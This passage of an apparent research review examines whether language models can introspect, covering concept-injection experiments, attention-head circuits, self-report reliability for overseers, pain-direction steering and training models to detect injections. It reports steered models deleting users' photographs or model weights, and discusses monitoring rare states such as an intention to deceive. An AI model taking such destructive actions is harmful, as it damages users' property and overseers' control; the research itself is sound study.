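Most of the remaining answers were "none". When the models named a position, it was usually the one the router heads carried. But the router heads couldn't restore reporting on their own. In injected runs with the gate heads set to their clean values, the models still answered "none" 53.9% to 76.3% of the time, even when the router heads carried a location.

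This is close to a double dissociation, and it avoids some of the usual weaknesses. Zou and colleagues chose the heads using ordered digits, and the pattern held in the other five versions of the task. They also changed the information the heads carried instead of only removing it. They acknowledge that the separation isn't complete, because both groups of heads affect how often the model reports a position.

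It is less certain that the gate heads are specific to changes inside the model. The search selected heads that shift the model's answer from "none" to one of the labels, and these heads might do the same for any question with those answers. To test this, researchers could patch the heads while asking the model which of the ten words is a colour, when none of them is.

The injection was extreme, adding a vector three to six times as long as the activation already there, in the first few layers. A control is evidence against the possibility that injecting this early amounts to changing a word in the text. When the list contained the concept's name and no vector was injected, the models picked the name's position in at most about 11% of runs.

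The two circuit studies differ on the role of attention. In Gemma-3-27B no single head or attention layer was critical, but Zou's team found influential heads in all three of its models. The tasks may explain this, since naming a position requires moving information from there to the end of the prompt, and attention heads move information between positions. Zou's team also searched for heads that work jointly and didn't study MLPs.

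### A signal that the answer denies

*Latent Introspection* studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model that could detect injections into its earlier context but usually denied them. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" directly and used the logit lens to follow it from layer to layer.

The injection affected layers 21 to 42, but a clear difference between injected and clean runs appeared only at about layer 48. The logit-lens probability of "yes" on injected runs approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. In the final output it was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection.

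The prompt that raised the final probability to 39.9% included a document that explained how information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. Accuracy, the average of the success rates on injected and clean runs, rose from 50% to about 70%. With documents about gardening or the history of human introspection, or with meaningless filler text, it was at most 57%.

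Three other results make it doubtful that the model reports its states better once it understands how it can know them. Qwen did almost as well or better when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained its weights, so an accurate explanation wasn't necessary. It did best, at 84%, when the prompt contained filler text and asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the model then claimed an injection in 97% of the clean runs.

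Qwen carries some information about which concept the researchers injected. They asked it to pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine and measured how much information its choice gave about the true answer. Perfect identification would score 3.17 bits, and the informative document raised Qwen's score from 0.61 to 1.05. Success varied by concept. Qwen almost never identified "bread", but it gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the injected concept. However, it also gave "programming" an average of 43% across all nine injected concepts, perhaps because it is a coding model.

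The late fall in "yes" resembles the default "no" in Gemma, and *Latent Introspection* calls Gemma's circuit a plausible counterpart. The team didn't ablate or patch anything in Qwen, so the resemblance is only suggestive. A "yes" in the middle layers doesn't prove the model recognised the injection there, since a lingering trace of "death" could make it say some concept was salient.

### First-order and second-order processes

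Lindsey's fourth criterion requires a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another of the model's internal states. Evidence that a report depends on an internal state doesn't establish that the model has a second-order representation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that everything a language model does depends on its activations. When a model judges a film review to be negative, it uses an internal representation of sentiment, but that isn't normally called introspection.

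The paper explains the difference by comparing two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, such as their types, and act on it. Language models certainly use their activations, and the dispute is over whether they can also obtain descriptions of those activations and act on them.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about animals. Some experiments seemed to show that monkeys know when they remember something, but critics replied that a first-order process could explain the behaviour. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, progress came only when researchers combined behavioural and neural evidence.

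### One rule, four accounts of introspection

The rule from Singh's team prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long. Suppose ordinary activations have lengths between 90 and 110 and the rule's threshold is 150. If researchers add a vector of length 150 at right angles to an activation of length 100, the result has a length of √(100² + 150²), or about 180, and the rule prints "my activations were altered". Whether this counts as introspection depends on how introspection is defined.

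Under Comşa and Shanahan's "lightweight" account, the report represents the model's own state, because it is accurate and the state it describes causes it. *Latent Introspection* also requires privileged access, and the rule that produces the report meets this requirement.

The philosophers David Armstrong and William Lycan defended inner-sense accounts, which treat introspection as a kind of perception directed inwards. On these accounts, a scanner in the mind monitors and represents other mental states. The rule monitors something, but its output might only vary with the vector's length without representing it, just as a pavement gets wet when it rains without representing the rain. An inner-sense theorist could reject the rule for this reason or accept it as a very crude scanner.

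David Rosenthal's higher-order-thought account is more demanding. It holds that people are aware of a mental state because they have a thought that they are in it. The rule has no such thought. It would work the same way if the programmer changed the word "altered" to "pizza", so it doesn't depend on what the report means.

Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own minds largely by interpreting themselves, using the same kind of inference they apply to others. The bare rule infers nothing, so it doesn't count as introspection in this sense either. A language model could meet this standard by using such a rule as evidence. It might detect something unusual, combine this with the prompt's statement that a researcher injects thoughts on half of the trials, and conclude that this must be one of them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that this kind of introspection is easier to achieve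 and instead criticizes claims that models inspect their own states.

### What the circuits add

The models in these studies don't use the literal length rule. Gemma-3-27B was slightly less likely to detect longer concept vectors, with a correlation of −0.15. In the ten-position task, random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors produced no more position reports than clean runs did. This comparison favours the concept vectors, because Zou and colleagues chose the concepts the models located best but didn't select the random vectors in this way. Even so, a rule based only on length should have given similar results for both kinds of vector.

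They also compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located badly. An attention head scores a position by multiplying a query vector, which represents the features the head responds to, with that position's key vector. Only the part of a key change that lies along the query affects the score, so even a large change has no effect if it is perpendicular to the query. The main change to the keys was 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the well-located concepts, but its component along the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times larger. Whether a model reports a change thus depends more on how much of the change lies along its heads' queries than on the change's total size.

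Ruling out the length rule doesn't rule out other first-order rules. "Say yes when the gates are inactive" is more complicated and responds to many directions, but like the length rule, it could work without the model representing what is being detected. The main gate's role in ordinary text also supports this reading, because the gate is active around "a resounding NO" and so seems to represent the coming answer rather than the condition of the model's activations.

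Zou's team argues that its results support a functional form of metacognition, because the model processes information about the injection and then regulates whether to express it. The crossed test does show that the injection doesn't translate directly into a position label. But a burglar alarm can be organised the same way, with a main switch and a window panel, without either part representing the alarm's own state. The switch determines whether the alarm sounds, and the panel shows which window is open. Turning off the switch silences the alarm even if the panel still shows the right window.

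### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Researchers could look for a monitor, a component that is necessary for the report but not for the concept's ordinary effects. With "bread" injected, ablating the monitor should stop the model from reporting an injection while leaving it just as inclined to write about bread. A different ablation should reduce that inclination without affecting the report. The Gemma results partly meet this test. Restoring the gates cut detection by about three quarters but reduced naming of the concept after a prefilled "yes" only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This separates detection from naming, but it doesn't distinguish a monitor from a general tendency to say "no".

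Researchers could make that distinction by copying a component's activity from an injected run into a clean one and checking how this same patch changes the answers to several questions. The table gives the expected answers for three things the component might do.

| Question | Favours "yes" over "no" | Represents "something is odd" | Represents "my activations were altered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
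| Was this a control trial? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the text of this prompt strange? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did another model receive an injection? | Yes | Possibly yes | No |

A component in the last column would be good evidence for an inner sense, because its effect would depend on what it represents, not on which word answers the question. The last row matters most for a higher-order thought, which must attribute the state to the model itself. The component should also stay inactive when only the prompt steers the model toward a concept, as in the condition that Singh's team added.

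Researchers could test the inferential account by blocking the attention that carries the prompt's explanation of the experiment to the end of the text. If the model still registered a change but no longer attributed it to an injection, its usual report would depend on an inference from that explanation. If the model still attributed the change to an injection, the attribution would have to come from another source.

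Under the lightweight account, a report only has to be accurate and have the right cause to count as introspection, so none of these experiments could change whether it qualifies. Supporters and critics of the account can agree on every detail of the circuit and still disagree about whether to call it introspection.

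## Whether results from injected states carry over to ordinary self-reports

People who ask a model how it reached an answer, or whether a conversation upsets it, want to know about a state that arose in ordinary use. Concept-injection experiments test reports about states that an experimenter induced. The experimenter chooses the vector, its length and the tokens it affects, and usually tells the model in the prompt that an injection may occur. A model could report induced states well and ordinary states poorly, or the reverse.

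The injected vectors may also be unlike anything the model computes on its own. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT. The feature matching the concept was among a vector's 20 largest components at most 0.4% of the time, far less often than expected if the vectors matched the model's own concepts. But an autoencoder can spread one concept over many features, so part of the mismatch may come from the autoencoder.

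Self-reports can also depend more on the prompt than on the model's state. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), researchers asked three models what they would answer if steered towards an emotion such as joy, then compared these predictions with what the steered models wrote. Without examples, the predictions were slightly closer to the steered answers for the emotion in question. After four examples from a different emotion, they were closer to the steered answers for the emotion in the examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, this shift was about 14% as large as the effect of direct steering on the same measure. The researchers didn't steer the models during the predictions, so the result concerns hypothetical states, not present ones.

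Ordinary states are hard to test because the text produces them. If a model reads a sad story and reports sadness, anyone who read the story could guess the same, so the report doesn't demonstrate privileged access. Injection avoids this problem, but only by creating an artificial state. Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment with swapped requests is a partial compromise, because the activations they swapped in came from a real run but didn't match the text the model was reading.

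Without an intervention, researchers can only look for correlations. The independent researcher ZackDadfar reports in a forum comment that when Llama 70B wrote "loop" during a long self-examination, its activations tended to resemble earlier ones (*r* = 0.44). The correlation disappeared when the model used such words to describe other things. However, a model that has begun to repeat itself could call this a loop just from reading its own text.

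Spontaneous comments on steering have the same weakness. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from their task and found that Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with remarks such as "wait, that's not right" at a rate of 3.8%. The model had already written irrelevant text by then, so it could have been reacting to that text rather than detecting the steering.

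### How often a report would be right

Suppose a model reports 20% of injections, roughly as Claude Opus 4.1 did at its best setting, and has a false-positive rate of 3%, about the most that Lindsey's control trials allow. If *p* is the share of trials in which the state is present, the probability that a report is right is

0.20 × *p* ÷ [0.20 × *p* + 0.03 × (1 − *p*)].

The table applies this formula to 10,000 trials.

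| State present in | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trial in 2 | 1,000 | 150 | 87% |
| 1 trial in 10 | 200 | 270 | 43% |
| 1 trial in 100 | 20 | 297 | 6% |

The model is equally sensitive in every row, but its reports become less trustworthy because it has more trials in which to raise a false alarm. Lindsey injected concepts in half of the trials, but many states an overseer might want to detect, such as an intention to deceive, are probably much rarer.

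The 3% is an upper bound on the false-positive rate, and if the true rate is zero, every report is right. Researchers would have to show that the rate is below about 0.2% to establish that at least half of the reports would be right when the state occurs in one trial in 100. That would take roughly 1,500 control trials without a false positive. The controls would also have to resemble ordinary use, because false-positive rates can change sharply with the wording of the prompt, as they did in Gemma-3-27B.

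The absence of a report is even less informative. With the same numbers, if the state is present in 1% of all trials, it is still present in 0.8% of the trials without a report.

### Comparing self-reports with an outside observer

Even an accurate self-report may contain only what a reader could have inferred from the model's text. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested for this in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He gave each model ordinary benchmark questions and altered one part of its computation, for example by adding noise at one layer or setting an attention head to zero. He then asked the model whether anything had changed and how confident it was.

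Reports had to be more common than in control runs with no alteration. They also had to be more common than after a random change that disturbed the output equally, because otherwise the model might have been responding only to the disruption. And they had to be more accurate than the answers of an unaltered copy of the model given only the visible text.

Ferrara measured detection by the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a control run, counting ties as half. Over 11,216 pairs of trials from two of the models, the result was 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A linear probe identified altered runs from the activations with 95.8% accuracy in one of these models and 75.0% in the other. After he fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, it classified all 200 test trials correctly, including 100 with directions not used in training.

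The null result is stronger evidence about what the models say than about whether they are sensitive to the alterations. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every usable trial, and a constant answer scores exactly 0.5 even if the probabilities behind it change. Its stated confidence, however, fell after an alteration often enough to give a score of 0.647. The drop could reflect the alteration specifically, or the disruption could have made the model less confident about everything.

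Some controls were also weaker than planned. Ferrara intended to compare each report with the best of three observers but ran only the weakest, an untrained copy of the same model. Since no model's reports beat even that observer, a stronger one wouldn't change the conclusion. He managed to match the disruption from random changes in only one model.

Noise injected at one layer has no obvious name, and training may never have required a model to describe it. A state with a clear meaning and a known effect on behaviour is a fairer test of self-report.

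### An injected pain state

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for such a state in 25 models. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and control sentences that shared one property with pain, such as fear or a harmless bodily sensation. They built a pain direction from this contrast, with a clean-up step like the one Sofroniew and colleagues used for their emotion vectors. They then checked the direction on sentences about injuries that don't hurt. These scored well below painful sentences but above the other controls, so the direction still carries some information about injury.

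Tagliabue and colleagues then steered their fine-tuned Qwen models and offered them buttons with harmful effects. The models chose to delete the user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did this even when the button offered no relief. The researchers conclude that the steering direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it makes the models try to escape a bad state.

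Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models report the state produced by injecting a pain vector. He added the vector while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, then asked in a new turn what had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Before replying, the model processed the transcript again, either with the vector re-applied to the earlier text or without it. Both conditions used the same transcript, including the answer written under the injection, so any additional correct reports in the first condition had to come from the activations.

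Ferrara used 120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four doses. He tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the model from denying feelings. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the model never named pain. In the remaining one, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and in 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B, with or without its own adapter, never named pain in 2,880 trials.

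In these tests, the vector was switched off before the model answered, so Ferrara repeated them with the vector on throughout the question and the reply. As a control, he asked the same steered model to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage written by someone else, since steering could make it attribute pain to anything. The table includes this test with the other measurements. A dose of 0.6 means the vector is 0.6 times as long as an average activation, close to the dose Tagliabue and colleagues used.

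| Measurement | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes photographs instead of turning on a lamp, no vector | not tested | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Same choice with the pain direction | not tested | 44.3% | 29.5% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy of a probe that separates pain from sadness | 100% | 99–100% | 98–99% | 100% |
| Names pain after training to report it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
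| Names pain in itself, dose 0.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Names pain in itself, dose 1.5 | 37.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Names pain in the neutral passage, dose 1.5 | 38.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |

Llama's 37.8% is weak evidence of self-report because the model found pain just as often in someone else's neutral passage (last row). The only reliable excess in naming pain was 2.2 percentage points, in Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter. At the highest dose, under one wording and with the vector off during the reply, Llama also showed a 6.7-point excess in reporting some change without calling it pain. With so many comparisons, a few excesses of this size could occur by chance.

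The lower dose gives the better test. At the higher dose, 1.5, the models often stopped answering the question and wrote about being worthless or a fraud instead, so another model had to classify most of the replies.

### Influence without a report

Injecting the pain direction into Qwen2.5-32B raised the rate at which it chose to delete the photographs by 80 percentage points, but similar doses didn't increase its reports of pain. The activations contained the information, and training could connect it to the right word. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were also influenced by something they didn't report.

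The effect on behaviour was also fairly specific to pain. With sadness in place of pain, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 29.2% of trials, and with a random vector in 22.5%. But when the other button did nothing, sadness and pain had almost the same effect (55.9% and 56.2%). In a related task that offered relief, the results depended heavily on button order. The pain direction led the model to delete the user's files in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described the delete button first, but in 9.4% when that button came second.

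As with any single dissociation, one measure may be more sensitive than the other. Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports in the main experiment, so its default answer may be too strong for a moderate effect to change. Ferrara checked for hidden effects in the smaller models, but not in the 32B model, by measuring the probabilities of the answers. In Llama, injecting "ocean" multiplied the probability of the "ocean" option by about nine, while injecting pain left the probability of "pain" almost unchanged. Some of the ocean effect came from the model's altered text, but the comparison still makes a hidden shift towards "pain" unlikely in Llama.

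Alternatively, "pain" may be the wrong word for the injected state. When Ferrara steered Llama with the pain direction and had it complete "I feel:", Llama wrote about guilt, stupidity and worthlessness but never used a word for physical pain. A model in that state might reasonably reject all five options. Free descriptions partly address this problem, and in the smaller models they showed no excess either, but the judge still had to sort them under fixed labels such as pain and sadness. The trained reporter's answers don't establish whether "pain" is the right word, because training could attach almost any label to a direction that a probe can separate.

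The method can detect some self-reports of emotion, so its failure to find reports of pain can't be because it misses every emotion. With the vector on throughout at the higher dose, Qwen2.5-7B attributed fear to itself in 37.2% of trials and to the neutral passage in 7.5%. Across 20 tests of sadness and fear, the self-report rate was higher than the rate for the passage in six and lower in two.

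The null result suggests that if one of these models denies being in pain when asked in these ways, its denial is almost no evidence about whether this direction is active. With no correct reports in 120 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, and a different question or a larger model might produce more correct reports. The result also doesn't show that these models fail to report naturally occurring states, since the injected state may differ from them. It gives no evidence about whether the direction involves any felt pain.

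### Training models to report injections

If a model has the information but doesn't report it, training may help. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on injections of 500 concepts. In half of the training examples, the model had to identify a real injection. The rest contained no injection, random noise, or a concept that didn't match the one the prompt suggested.

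After training, the models were tested on 121 new concepts. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2%, with no false positives in the control trials. Before training, it had detected 7.9%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3%.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain why such a detector should be learnable. Suppose that activations along a concept's direction normally vary around an expected value with a standard deviation of 2. Adding 6 moves the activation by 3 standard deviations. If the detector reports anything more than 2 standard deviations above the expected value, it will catch 84% of these injections and give false alarms on 2.3% of ordinary runs. If the experimenter adds only 3, it will catch 31%. With many dimensions, the corresponding signal-to-noise ratio is

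*α*√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*),

where *α* is the injection strength, *v* the vector and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how activations normally vary together. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose sharply with strength as this predicts, from 0% at 0.5 to 94% at 2.

The same analysis suggests why skill at detecting injections might not carry over to ordinary states. The ideal detector compares the activation with the value expected for that prompt. When a sad story makes a model represent sadness, the sadness is part of the expected value, so the detector finds no difference. A model could therefore be excellent at detecting injections but unable to describe any state that the text itself caused.

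The trained skill also depended on how researchers built the vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was 64% to 96% for methods whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but 1% to 9% for methods whose vectors pointed in other directions. A general ability to notice altered activations should have worked for both.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, used the test with ten numbered sentences as a training task. Training on concepts raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at naming the sentence that contained the injection from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over layers and injection strengths. Training on random vectors raised it only to 14.9%. Concept training improved the 8-billion-parameter model less, from 16.8% to 28.3%.

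The researchers also asked the 1-billion-parameter model which of two injections was stronger, a question it hadn't seen in training. Its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so on average the model had mainly stopped doing worse than chance, though the researchers take the rise as a sign that it learned a general way of reading its activations. The model reached 100% at its best combination of layer and strengths, which shows some transfer in favourable conditions.

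### Revealing an ability or installing a detector

If training reveals an existing ability, learning to report a few states should help a model report others. Ferrara tested this by training models on six directions, including pain, fear and joy, and testing them on five new ones. Qwen2.5-7B named the trained directions every time and the new ones in 0% to 6% of trials. It called sadness "pain" in every trial and usually called anger "fear", which were the labels of the closest trained directions. Llama named none of the new directions correctly. The models seem to have learned to detect particular vectors, although Ferrara points out that training never rewarded the new labels and may have taught the models to avoid them.

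Fonseca Rivera and Africa found better transfer to new concepts, possibly because they trained on 500 concepts. They also found that part of the necessary computation existed before training. In Gemma 2 9B, the layers after an injection gradually turn the vectors for different concepts towards one shared direction, which the trained model uses to detect an injection. The untrained model transforms the vectors in a similarly predictable way, but inserting its result into the trained model doesn't trigger a report. They conclude that training redirects an existing process towards a new output.

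This evidence suggests that the information was already in the models, but that training built at least part of the connection between that information and their reports. The earlier experiment that weakened Gemma-3-27B's refusals is better evidence of an existing ability, because detection rose steeply without any training examples about injections.

A model trained to report injections may still be useful even if it could not do so before training, but its reports need the same validation as those of an external probe. Training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, though reducing the strength of the added weights by a tenth recovered some of this loss and kept detection high. Detecting an injection did not help models resist it. After training, vectors that favoured a wrong answer succeeded more often in all five models tested, and their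 success rate in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 21.2% to 34.8%.

### Steering claims of experience

Nobody knows whether a model's claims about conscious experience are correct, and developers directly influence those claims. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that AI companies train models to deny having consciousness or feelings, and measures these denials in 115 models. A denial may therefore reflect training, regardless of what is happening in the model.

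In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input. When the researchers then asked about direct subjective experience, the models claimed to have it in 66% to 100% of trials. Six almost never claimed it after writing about Roman history, after generating ideas about consciousness, or when asked without any preparation. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed it in every trial without preparation.

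The team then steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse-autoencoder features related to deception and roleplay. After the self-focus prompt, the model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. They argue that amplifying roleplay should have made these claims more common if the claims were roleplay, and suggest that the model may instead be roleplaying when it denies being conscious. As support, they report that the model scored 0.44 on a test of truthful answers with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified.

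This is good evidence that the claims depend on something these features affect, but there are other explanations for the direction of the effect. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a model can produce the language of experience from human self-descriptions in its training data without representing this as a performance. The claims would then not require deception or roleplay, but they still wouldn't be evidence of experience. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

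The control prompts also make it harder to argue that ordinary denials are lies. If the denials were lies, suppressing deception should have produced claims of experience after the other prompts too, but it produced none. Berg and colleagues could reply that the model has experiences only while it attends to itself, in which case the ordinary denials would be honest. That would explain the result, but the self-focus prompt could also have produced it by introducing a style of writing in which claims of experience are likely.

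The truthfulness test doesn't settle the matter either. The model answers factual questions more accurately with the features suppressed than with them amplified, but we can conclude that its claims about experience also become more accurate only if we assume that it has access to the relevant facts about itself. Ferrara's experiment shows why this assumption matters. Under one wording, the adapter that removes denials of feeling changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers without making them track the injected state. The model reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, whether or not he had injected anything.

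Researchers can use steering to learn what makes a model claim to be conscious, but not whether the claim is true. They can compare a model's report of an injected concept with the concept they injected, but have nothing comparable for a claim of experience. A model with experiences and a model that imitates human descriptions of them could both produce the 96% and 16% results. Berg and colleagues say that stronger evidence would be activations showing that the prompt creates a process important in theories of consciousness, such as broadcasting information throughout a system. The strength of that evidence would still depend on whether the theory is right.
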